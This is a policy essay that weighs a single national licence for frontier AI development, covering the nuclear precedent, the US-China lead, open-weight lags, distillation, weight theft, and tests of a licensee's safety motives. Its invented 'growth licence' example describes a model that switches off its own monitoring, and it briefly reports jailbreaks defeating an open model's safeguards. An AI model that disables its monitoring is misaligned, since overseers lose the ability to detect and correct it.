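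The 1954 Act also created a conflict of interest by requiring the commission both to encourage the nuclear industry and to protect the public from it. Critics came to believe that the commission neglected safety for the sake of growth. At hearings that began in 1972, some of the government's own experts doubted whether the commission's rules for emergency cooling systems, which keep a reactor from melting if it loses its normal coolant, were strict enough. In 1974 Congress passed a law that abolished the commission, gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and moved research and development to a separate agency.

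Congress took twenty years to make that change, and the conflict would be at least as strong in a government AI project, because the officials who had staked public money and national prestige on it would also decide whether to halt it. A state that wanted to run the licensee itself would therefore need an independent inspector from the start.

### Where the nuclear analogy fails

Politicians often compare AI with the atomic bomb. In February 2025 the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that such comparisons are misdirecting AI policy, and that the government needs time to deal with the many threats advanced AI could pose.

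Gibbons does find the comparison with nuclear weapons useful as a warning against giving one person too much power. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. But unlike a nuclear weapon, which kills directly, a released model causes harm later, through the people who misuse it, and no one releases nuclear weapons for the public to use and improve.

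A sole licence would reduce the number of people who could release a dangerous model, but it would give the head of the licensee something closer to a president's authority over nuclear weapons. Some nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to approve a launch, and a state could apply the same rule to a licensee's most important decisions.

The monopoly of 1946 was also much easier to create, because the government had built the atomic industry during the war and had few private owners to displace. Private companies built today's frontier AI. If the government took over the leading developers and compensated their owners, as it did the owners of fissionable material, the cost would be enormous.

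The most important difference is that inspectors can check whether any plutonium is missing. If a laboratory receives 10 kilograms and sends 4 elsewhere, it should have 6 left, so if inspectors find only 5.5, they know that half a kilogram is missing. If somebody copies an AI model, the original is still there, so nothing appears to be missing. The copy works just as well, and the thief can make more at almost no cost.

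The 1946 Act also relied on keeping each researcher's supply of fissionable material below the amount needed for a bomb. Better designs can reduce that amount, but physics sets a minimum. No comparable minimum is known for the computation needed to train a dangerous AI model, so a compute threshold cannot offer the same lasting protection.

Advanced chips are the closest thing in AI to fissionable material because a state can count them. A register of chips would help the state enforce a sole licence, but it would be much less useful for finding a stolen copy of a model, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

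## Would one licence reduce the danger? Foreign rivals, open weights and theft

A national licence binds only the people and companies the state can enforce it against. The Court of Justice did not count a similar weakness against the German betting monopolies, but evasion does less damage in betting. Even if a fifth of all bets go to foreign bookmakers, a monopoly can still protect the people who place the rest. A national AI licence may not protect anyone if a foreign developer loses control of a powerful system.

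A sole licence could still reduce the total risk. Suppose four domestic developers and two foreign ones each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 26.5%, and replacing the four domestic developers with one that has the same 5% risk cuts it to 14.3%. But if the two foreign developers rush in response and their risks rise to 12% each, the total returns to about 26%. The licence passes the suitability test only if foreign developers are far enough behind, do not speed up too much in response, and cannot simply copy or steal what the licensee makes.

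### How far behind China is

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". In March 2026, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7%, or 39 points, on Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. Under the rating formula used in chess, a 39-point lead means voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Stanford HAI also warns that a high Arena ranking may partly reflect adaptation to the leaderboard.

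CAISI, the American government's testing office, reached a very different result. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and put it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). On the tests DeepSeek chose, the gap looked like two months. In one mathematics competition, DeepSeek's model scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another computer language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers cannot prepare for questions they have never seen, so the longer estimate is probably more accurate.

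Later estimates of the gap mostly fall between six and nine months. *China's AI runs on American chips*, published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, puts it at six and a half months. In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published by Tom's Hardware, suggested it could grow to nine. The United States had tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent advanced chips to Chinese companies, and Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, had reportedly delayed its releases as a result.

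China also has dozens of capable developers, as *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) points out. An American licence would leave all of them free to continue, and if one failed, it would make little difference to the others.

### Whether one project would lengthen the lead

Hadshar and Davidson, in a note for Forethought, start from the idea that a country with a longer lead can slow down for longer without being overtaken. A single project would pool American chips, so it might move faster at first and then have more time to pause when its systems became dangerous. For example, if a seven-month lead grew to twelve, the project could pause for ten months and still be two months ahead, provided China kept going at its old speed.

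They also give three reasons why the lead might shrink. China might merge its own developers in response, perhaps more efficiently than the United States. The American project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive than the companies it replaced. China might also try to hold the American project back, for instance by blockading Taiwan. Their best guess is that centralisation would intensify the race, but they accept they could be wrong if China lacked the chips to speed up.

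That exception looks fairly plausible. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. Even if China gave all its chips to one developer, an American project that pooled US chips would have far more.

A longer lead helps only if the government is willing to use it. Hadshar and Davidson expect that leaders who had justified a single project by the need to beat China would find it harder to halt at the crucial moment. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian recalls asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks that fear of China makes any lead seem too small. If so, a sole licensee would still feel unable to stop, even with no domestic rivals.

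A pause might shrink the American lead by less than the length of the pause, because Chinese developers depend on following American ones. They adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work, and they train on American models' answers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not do this, instead of six or seven.

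Suppose the United States had a seven-month lead and paused for six months. If China continued at full speed, the lead would fall to one month. If China went at half speed because it had fewer new models to copy, it would fall only to four. This is a good argument that the United States could slow down without an agreement with China, but it is not an argument for having one developer, since a compulsory slowdown for several would give China just as little to copy.

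### What anyone can download

When a foreign developer releases an open-weight model, people in the licensee's country can download it too. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days before each major open model's release a publicly available closed model first matched its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. It was still the best open model on 3 December, when it was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. An American sole licence could have stopped Ergo but not Kimi, so the best model people can download would have been just as capable.

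Other measures give longer lags. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. Across 17 tests, *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated the lag in hacking skills at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten for most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the best open model near the top of that range.

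On these figures, rivals would take between two and ten months to match any capability a licensee released. The licensee could stay ahead for longer by withholding its best model, because all these measures start from the day a closed model becomes available.

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic tried to restrict a dangerous capability by giving only trusted defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks on its own. The defenders used it to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in critical software. About five months later, Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.3 had similar abilities, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). In the study's simulated tests, simple tricks defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues published their analysis for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu,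 but CAISI had also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

The restriction therefore gave defenders a useful head start of about five months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, a public model of this kind, turned security fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet delivered to users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. But Anthropic gained those five months by restricting one model, without closing any competitor. A sole licence would have to produce a much longer delay to justify its much greater drawbacks.

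Many people who download the largest models cannot run them. Mozilla's recommended setup for Kimi K3 uses 64 or more specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The best open model that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below the leader. These hardware requirements would hinder amateurs much more than foreign governments or criminals with money to rent computers.

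The state could also ban the use of foreign models, but a ban would meet strong resistance. The White House threatened one in July 2026, and within days 235 companies had signed a letter against restricting open models, according to *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* on the Japanese technology site @IT. By then Chinese models handled 63% of the text that businesses processed through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, up from 4.5% in early 2025. Open models also help defenders. When Hugging Face was under attack, safeguards blocked closed models from helping, so the company used the open model GLM.

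### Why a fixed compute threshold loses force

A domestic company could download a foreign model and improve it with much less computation than it would need to train one from scratch. The law would have to specify whether this counted as building a frontier system. Even for models trained from scratch, a limit on computation soon becomes outdated. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the computation used to train five models, and its overall score for each.

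| Model | Released | Training computation (operations) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Three months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 matched it with about an eighth of the computation. Kimi K2.5 used little more than a quarter of the computation GPT-4 did and scored 22 points higher. A ban on exceeding 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's order, would have covered Grok 4 but not Kimi K2.5, which was about as capable. The computation figure for Grok 4 is speculative, and some of the Chinese models' efficiency may come from copying stronger models, but a regulator would still face the problem of capable models that fall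 below the limit.

Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that training costs halve every eight months. If the computation needed for a given ability falls at the same rate, the regulator would have to cut the threshold by about 65% every year to keep the ban equally strict.

Running a model about as good as GPT-4 cost $20 per million tokens three years ago and costs $0.40 now, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. A regulator cannot use this 50-fold drop to work out how far to lower a training threshold, because it also reflects competition between sellers and cheaper ways of running a finished model.

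OpenAI has proposed another measure, perplexity, which records how well a model predicts text it has not seen. It would capture gains in efficiency that a count of operations misses. But thezvi objects in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it covers only the first stage of training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are almost three years apart but score about the same, because most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages. A ban based on perplexity would have missed that progress.

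### Learning from a rival's answers

Distillation is a way of copying a model without stealing it. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The copy is usually imperfect, but the developer avoids some of the cost of working out how to produce good answers.

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, The Decoder reported. Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress. American companies treat distillation as a breach of their terms of service, but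 those terms are hard to enforce against a company in China.

A sole licence would make distillation slightly harder, because a company the licensee had blocked could not turn to an equally good American model. Several developers could get much of the same protection by warning each other about suspicious customers. Neither arrangement would stop a determined copier from opening new accounts. The licensee could protect itself fully only by refusing to sell access to its best model, which would leave the public with little benefit from the monopoly.

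### Fewer targets or a richer one

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the whole model without its developer's safeguards. Forethought lists several reasons why a single project might be harder to steal from. It would have fewer separate security systems that could fail, more money to spend on each, and probably the government's best protection. But a spy agency would try harder, and perhaps sooner, to steal from a project that held the combined work of every American developer.

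Suppose three companies each have a 10% chance of losing a frontier model to thieves in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is 27%, so a single project would be safer if its chance of theft stayed below that. If a theft from the single project did twice as much damage, the project's chance of theft would have to stay below roughly half that figure. A merged project could also grow to have more staff and buildings to protect than the three companies combined.

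Two incidents in October 2026 illustrate the risks from outsiders and insiders. The security company Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another firm's software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* reports that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said no model weights were exposed. That month, police also arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested*. The engineer pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had reached its weights.

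A single project would also depend on suppliers and employees, so a licence would not remove either route to theft. The incidents are too few, and too far from an actual theft of weights, to show whether one target is safer than three. Hadshar and Davidson think centralisation is more likely to stop criminals and weaker states than China, which has the skill and the motive to keep trying. They also think the government could, in principle, provide or require strong security at several companies, which would protect the models without closing any of the companies.

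### Whether rival teams can be merged

A merger would have to preserve what makes the companies good at research, and a government cannot seize much of that. The former frontier-company engineer jhallard explains in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that developers have no reliable recipe for a better model. They rely on the judgement of fairly few researchers, who often cannot write down what they know. A new owner could take over the chips, but a method designed for one company's models may not work well with another's.

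Meta hired leading researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, yet by early 2026 it had not rejoined the leading group. This suggests that hiring talented people is not enough to build a good team. A merger of OpenAI and Anthropic would be especially awkward, because senior OpenAI employees founded Anthropic after disagreeing with the company about safety. Many of the most important researchers are rich enough to resign.

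In February 2026 the American government threatened to use the Defense Production Act to change Anthropic's terms of service, and then designated the company a supply-chain risk. In a scenario based on this dispute, jhallard imagines officials forcing a company to remove a model's refusals to do certain military work. In the scenario, employees work fewer late nights. Three or four senior people leave, probably starting with safety researchers, and their teams have to reorganise. Investors then become nervous, and the government has to fund the company. It also adds security clearances and reporting rules, which slow the work further. Eventually the government controls a company that is no longer at the frontier.

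The scenario is speculative, and under a sole licence researchers who left could not join another American frontier developer. More of them might therefore stay, but others might go abroad or stop working on AI. Clearance rules could also exclude many foreign employees, as the June 2026 export controls briefly did at Anthropic. If the safety researchers left first, the merger would weaken the project's safety work, on which the case for a licence most depends.

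Merging may become easier as AI does more of the research. According to jhallard, a company that depends on 200 irreplaceable people can resist the government much more effectively than one where 15 executives oversee largely automated work. A government that waited might therefore lose less knowledge in a merger, but the remaining staff would have less power to refuse dangerous orders.

### When exclusivity would help

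Exclusivity would help most if the licensee's lead were longer than the pauses it needed. A lead of six or seven months would allow several pauses like the one in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI suspended some of its training for two weeks, but MAGIC might have to wait years for proof that a model was safe. With a lead of two or three months, the licensee might feel as much pressure from China as companies now feel from each other.

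Controlling chips could extend the licence's reach beyond the country that granted it. Chinese developers still want American chips, and the November reports suggest that denying them access causes delays. But DeepSeek is moving its software to chips from the Chinese company Huawei, so this control may weaken. An international agreement would be more dependable if it bound China's many developers and allowed inspectors into data centres.

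Chip controls and international inspections would also make it easier to regulate several developers. If states could detect every large training run, they could stop a dangerous one whether it belonged to the only licensee or to one of five. A single licence would then add only the benefit of having fewer projects at home. That benefit would be small if foreign developers were close behind or if the merger drove away the people who knew how to make the systems safe.

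A government could measure several of these things before closing any company. It could test American and Chinese models, including unreleased American ones, on secret questions to find the real lead. It could compare how long defenders need to fix serious weaknesses with how long it takes before open models can exploit them. If open models were five months behind, holding a model back would protect people if repairs took three months, but only partly if they took eight. Confidential interviews could show how many essential researchers would stay after a merger. The government could also delay American releases for a few months and watch whether Chinese models kept improving at the same rate.

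## Telling a safety monopoly from a commercial one

A government that wanted a sole licence for the money would have good reason to call it a safety measure, since a court that followed *Zeturf* would reject economic grounds for it. But a government that really feared AI disasters would write different licence terms and make different decisions later. The consistency test is a check for those differences. American judges would probably not apply it to an Act of Congress, but legislators and journalists in any country could, because much of the evidence is in the licence and the licensee's accounts.

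### What each rationale predicts

| Licence term | Safety rationale | Commercial rationale |
|---|---|---|
| What others may not do | Build systems above a stated level of danger | Sell anything that takes customers from the licensee, even if it is harmless |
| Pace and volume of output | Small steps, each dependent on test results | As much as customers will buy, on dates fixed in advance |
| Pricing | No income target; strict rules on who may buy dangerous capabilities | Whatever price earns most |
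| Marketing | Plain information about uses and risks | Campaigns to win new users and increase use |
| Duration | Short, with reviews of whether the danger remains | Long enough for investors to recover their money |
| Use of profits | Safety research, inspection and compensation for harm | Dividends, expansion or the state budget |
| A safer rival | May replace the licensee or join it | Stays out |

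Some of these terms are much better evidence than others. Price is weak evidence, because a high price both discourages careless use and makes money. Marketing is ambiguous too. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that Anthropic told investors individual users are a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", meaning that people who like Claude go on to promote it at work. A sole licensee could promote a well-tested model this way even if the state granted the monopoly out of fear of untested ones. But the licensee would undermine that safety rationale if it played down known risks or built up demand for a model that inspectors had not yet approved.

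The best evidence comes from terms that an insincere government would be reluctant to accept. Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a government is sincere about safety. Every sincere government would make the licensee spend money on safety, but perhaps 80% of insincere ones would too, for appearances. Seeing a safety budget therefore raises the chance of sincerity only to 56%. If half of sincere governments would let a safer rival replace the licensee, and only 5% of insincere ones would, seeing a government allow this raises the chance from 50% to 91%.

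### Treating comparable dangers alike

A state does not have to treat every dangerous technology the same way. Under *Stoß*, German states could run some forms of gambling themselves and license others to private firms, provided the differences fitted their aim. For AI, the first step is to identify the danger the licence is supposed to prevent.

A government's treatment of foreign models can help show whether its monopoly serves safety or commerce. The American government cannot stop a Chinese company from training a model, so its failure to do so is not evidence of its motives. But it can decide whether American hospitals and banks may run that model. If it fears that developers will lose control of systems during training, it has less reason to worry about a finished foreign model. If it bans domestic rivals because their models might help hackers, it should be equally worried about a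 foreign model with the same skills. Letting companies sell that model untested would suggest that the ban protects the licensee's sales.

Military projects are a harder test because the state controls them. If the licensee and a defence ministry each ran a frontier project with an independent 5% chance of catastrophe, the total risk would be 9.75%, nearly twice the risk from the licensee alone. National security might justify keeping the military project secret, but not containing it less strictly, because a system that escapes from a military laboratory is no safer than one that escapes from a company.

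Specialised biological tools could fall below a general compute threshold. A model trained on genetic sequences might help someone design a pathogen, though it needs far less computation than a frontier system. President Biden's 2023 order therefore set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the general one. A sole licence with no such provision would let anyone build tools that pose a serious danger while keeping competitors out of the much larger market for general-purpose AI.

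### Holding the licensee to the aim

Inspectors could also examine the licensee's conduct by comparing the models it released with the ones they had advised it to hold back, and by checking whether bad test results ever changed its plans.

A licensee that released models quickly might argue, as the French betting monopoly did, that it had to offer attractive products to keep customers away from illegal or less careful suppliers. This could be a good reason to match what a foreign developer already offers, but it is a poor reason to go further, because customers cannot turn to a less careful supplier for a capability that nobody else has. The defence therefore does not cover the frontier models over which the licensee has its monopoly.

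Apparent inconsistency can also have an innocent explanation. In September 2026 Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei called for a slowdown. The company said the call mainly concerned future models able to automate AI research completely, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. This explanation is reasonable, because such models would be more dangerous. It would be more convincing if the company had stated in advance which test results would make it hold a model back, since a company can nearly always find some difference between the model it wants to sell and the ones it considers dangerous.

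### Changing the rule as the danger changes

A government that was sincere about safety would tighten the licence when the danger grew and relax it when the danger shrank, while one with commercial aims would tend to revise it only in the licensee's favour.

As AI methods improve, a fixed cap on the licensee becomes looser, which is easy to miss because nobody has decided to raise it. Suppose a regulator offsets the improvement by cutting the limit on outsiders by about 65% a year but leaves the licensee's cap at 10^27 operations. A year later, the licensee can build a system that would have needed 2.8 × 10^27 operations when the law passed.

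Relaxing the rules would not show that the government had been insincere about safety. The Court of Justice made this point in April 2026 about Germany's old ban on online casino games. It would be more suspicious if better inspection methods made it safe to license a second developer and the government did not consider doing so.

### Two invented licences

Suppose a country passes a law that opens with a warning that competition between AI developers could end in catastrophe. The law gives one company the sole right, for 20 years, to train models with more than 10^25 operations. The company must release a new flagship model every six months. It must earn $40 billion in its third year or pay a $2 billion penalty. The treasury receives 10% of the company's revenue. Other companies may sell equally capable foreign models if they pay the licensee a fee. The law does not mention military or biological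 systems.

This growth licence fails the check on comparable dangers. Paying the licensee a fee does not make a foreign model safer, so the fee can only protect the licensee's income.

It fails on conduct too. In April of the third year, inspectors find that the next model sometimes switches off its own monitoring. Repairs and new tests will take nine months, but the release is due in June. If the company waits, its revenue for the year will fall from $40 billion to $36 billion and it will owe the $2 billion penalty. Releasing the model on time is therefore worth $6 billion to the company before costs, and $400 million to the treasury through its share of revenue.

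The main safety argument for a monopoly is that a developer without rivals is free to stop. The growth licence removes that freedom by replacing the pressure of competition with a deadline. A judge could see this from the text of the law before any accident happened. The law also makes no provision for a newcomer that finds a much safer training method in the fifth year. The newcomer would have to sell the method to the licensee or wait 15 years to use it at the frontier.

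A research licence could use the same limit of 10^25 operations for unlicensed developers. The licensee may train one new frontier model a year, using at most twice the effective computation of the last one that inspectors approved. It receives $3 billion a year from the legislature regardless of its sales, and must spend at least half on safety work. Income from sales pays for inspections and repairing vulnerable software in hospitals and power grids. The licence lasts three years, and a developer with a better safety record can take it over. The same cap and inspectors cover the defence ministry's project. Biological models have a lower limit, and foreign models must pass the licensee's tests before banks or hospitals may use them.

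In the second year, a foreign company releases a model more capable than the licensee's, and ministers want to raise the cap fourfold. Raising it could be consistent with a safety monopoly if the licensee needs a similar model, kept inside its laboratory, to develop defences, but not if ministers want the licensee to regain its lead in sales.

The research licence passes all three checks as written, but it has weaknesses. An organisation that receives public money to study a danger has a reason to keep reporting that the danger is serious, so outsiders would have to review its findings. The terms also include no explanation of why two organisations under the same cap would be less safe than one.

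### What a private licensee might owe

Even if a government leaves revenue targets out of the licence, the licensee's loan agreements may contain them. Anthropic's 2026 share-sale filing contains an example. The company may borrow up to $42 billion from the chip designer Broadcom by issuing notes that can convert into shares. The interest rate is 9% but rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. On the full amount, the difference would be about $1.7 billion a year, close to the penalty in the growth licence.

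Computing contracts add to the pressure. Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases by its November amendment, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was about $16.9 billion, or roughly $68 billion a year at that pace, so without growth the payments would take all of that revenue. The company cannot easily withdraw, because about 80% of an earlier total of $518 billion was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. That share may not hold for the later total, which counts different things.

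Anthropic also depends on frequent releases. It told investors that new models drive its revenue and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old generated more than 80% of the company's revenue in the latest quarter. Anthropic also acknowledged that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

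A sole licence would remove some of the pressure Anthropic faces from strong competitors. Customers might keep paying for a nine-month-old model if nobody else could lawfully build a better one, so the 80% figure may overstate the revenue a licensee would lose by waiting. The licensee would still have its debts, and an opinion article in Common Dreams argues that such commitments create a powerful incentive against any pause. The article calls for a legal power to pause that no computing contract can override.

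The strength of the incentive depends on whether the company pauses training or withdraws a model. Anthropic has consistently had more demand than its computers can serve, according to Tom's Hardware, so if it paused training it could use many of the idle chips to serve customers. Withdrawing a model already on sale would be much more expensive, because the company would lose revenue while its payments continued.

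Anthropic also has unusual protection from its investors and lenders. Its seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust elects most of the board. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, and it expected about $79 billion more from its November share sale. The total is about three times its commitments for the coming year. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as safety required and "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

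That promise deserves some weight, but a company can change its promises. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a hostile account, points out that in 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. In February 2026 it replaced this commitment with published goals on which it grades itself. The founders' votes protect them from other shareholders but not from their own financial interest. Their shares were worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Several of the company's suppliers, including Broadcom, Nvidia and Google, also bought shares, so when Anthropic expands they profit from both its orders and its share price.

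### A government with shares in the licensee

The state may have a financial interest of its own. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* cites a Cato Institute count of 41 companies in which the American government has sought or acquired stakes during President Trump's second term. The headline overstates what the government owns. Cato Institute's *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* reports that only 15 of those deals had closed and four had closed in part, while the other 22 had only been announced. The largest of the 41 deals gave the government about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion in 2025.

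No frontier AI developer is known to have sold the government a stake, but the idea has had support from both industry and government. In July 2026 OpenAI reportedly offered a 5% stake, then worth about $42.6 billion, as part of a plan for equal stakes in all the leading developers. It was trying to ease political pressure, according to Avcioglu's *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (2026). CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that when TIME later asked Trump about investing in the two companies, he said "I might." Senator Sanders's bill goes much further and would give the government half of each company's stock, as well as votes and board seats, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

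Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that a 2% government stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, and notes that this would give the government a reason to help the company grow. A stake would also make caution expensive for the government. If a safety warning cut the value of a $2 trillion licensee by a tenth, a government with 5% of the shares would lose $10 billion, and one with half would lose $100 billion.

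A stake can also give the government a reason to create the monopoly. In the worked example from the commercial case, a government entitled to 5% of one competitor's earnings before training costs would get about 36, or 80 if it closed the other firm. With 5% of both, it would get about 71, so it would gain much less from closing one. Equal stakes in every developer, as OpenAI suggested, are therefore less dangerous than a stake in one. They could still give the government a reason to keep newcomers out, and American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* warns that a government shareholder would probably protect incumbents.

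The government could use its regulatory powers to get a stake in an AI company. Senior officials discussed taking shares in AI companies before the export-control dispute with Anthropic in June 2026, according to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*. Nothing public shows that the discussions influenced the dispute. But a company that needs officials' permission to release its models will find it hard to refuse them shares, and it might offer some in the hope of more lenient treatment.

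Kalash argues that a state cannot credibly be shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority at once without firm barriers between those roles. He would put the state's shares in a separate public fund and cap or suspend their votes, which would make it harder for ministers to control the company through its board. But ministers would still know how much public money depended on the share price. A treasury that took a percentage of the licensee's revenue would have much the same interest without owning any shares.

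### When the money matters too much

A commercial benefit does not make a safety reason false. AT&T profited from banning outside equipment, but its engineers may have sincerely feared that the equipment would damage the network. The European Court also accepts that a gambling monopoly may raise money for good causes as a side effect.

Profits can pay for safety as well. Anthropic said that safety work used 6% of the computing it devoted to AI research and development in a sample week in July, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. If that week was typical, 6% of the $5.9 billion it spent on training, research and internal computing in the first half of 2026 would be roughly $350 million. Although the share is small, a company with few customers could not have spent that much. A profitable licensee can also survive a long delay more easily than one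 running out of cash.

The commercial motive becomes disqualifying when it changes decisions that would have gone differently on safety grounds alone. If inspectors advise a delay and the government agrees despite the lost income, the motive has done no harm. If the government overrules them because the treasury needs the money, it has put revenue before safety. One such decision might be a mistake. But if honest officials faced eight close calls over several years, and were equally likely to decide each one either way, the chance that all eight would favour revenue would be 1 in 256. A record like that would therefore be strong evidence about the government's real aim.

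The terms of a licence can sometimes show that a monopoly is commercial before there is a record to judge. A licence that penalises delay, as the growth licence does, already puts income ahead of its stated purpose.

Dependence on the licensee's payments can have the same effect even if the terms are good. A government with a budget of $5 trillion could give up $5 billion a year without much difficulty, but for a government with a budget of $50 billion, that would be a tenth of the budget. If a developer with a clearly better safety record then applied to take over and offered to pay nothing, the poorer government might turn it away because it could not afford to lose the money.

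## Conditions for granting, supervising and ending the licence

A legislature that wants a sole licence to serve safety has to write the limits into the statute at the start, while the licensee still needs the state's permission. Ministers who have come to depend on its payments are unlikely to add them later. The arguments for and against a single developer suggest these terms:

| Term of the statute | Failure it guards against |
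|---|---|
| Published evidence that rules for several developers have failed | The state creates a monopoly that nobody needed |
| An open contest for the licence, or a publicly controlled licensee | Ministers choose a favourite |
| Compensation for excluded developers | Closed companies move abroad or work in secret |
| A safety board independent of the developer | The people who want the project to succeed judge its risks |
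| Power for staff and inspectors to halt work | A warning arrives too late |
| A ban on lobbying and political advertising | The licensee buys its own renewal |
| A duty to share access and older models | The public loses access to strong AI |
| A short term, with renewal only on new evidence | The monopoly outlasts the danger |
| Outside control over chips or model weights | The licensee ignores every other term |

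### Granting the licence

Before granting the licence, an agency would publish its evidence that frontier AI is dangerous, that binding rules for several developers have not worked, and that licensing only one would work better. Judges and the excluded companies could then challenge each claim. Some of the evidence would be secret, and a judge who reviewed it without the companies' experts would depend heavily on the government's experts.

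A government that sees a disaster coming may not have time to try other rules first, but it could order every developer to stop frontier training while it gathers evidence. This would protect people at least as well as closing all the developers but one. The companies could restart if the evidence turned out to be weak, whereas companies that had closed to make way for a licensee would soon lose their staff. A general halt would reduce the country's lead over foreign developers, so it could probably last only a few months.

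Under *Sporting Exchange*, a state has to open an exclusive licence to competition unless the licensee is a public body or under strict public control. A contest between AI developers might be fair only once, because by renewal the losers would have had no frontier experience for years. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) suggests having an international body own the models and hire one or more companies to develop them, with its member states voting on which companies to hire. This would help because the body could change contractors without losing its models, although much of the skill needed to improve them would leave with the old contractor's staff.

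Compensating the excluded companies would be expensive, since Anthropic alone was worth about $2 trillion when it listed its shares. The state could reduce the cost by letting them go on selling their existing models, and by buying only the chips and data centres they no longer needed. It could also pay them in the licensee's shares, but then the people best qualified to criticise the monopoly would profit from it.

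### Supervising the licensee

Hastings-Woodhouse gives a detailed plan for supervising a project that the American government controls. A civilian board of technical experts would have legal power to forbid the project from training a larger model or using an existing one in a new way in its research. The plan is based partly on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons facilities. The president appoints up to five members of that board, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may come from the same party. The Energy Department can reject the nuclear board's advice, but the AI project would have to obey its board's decisions.

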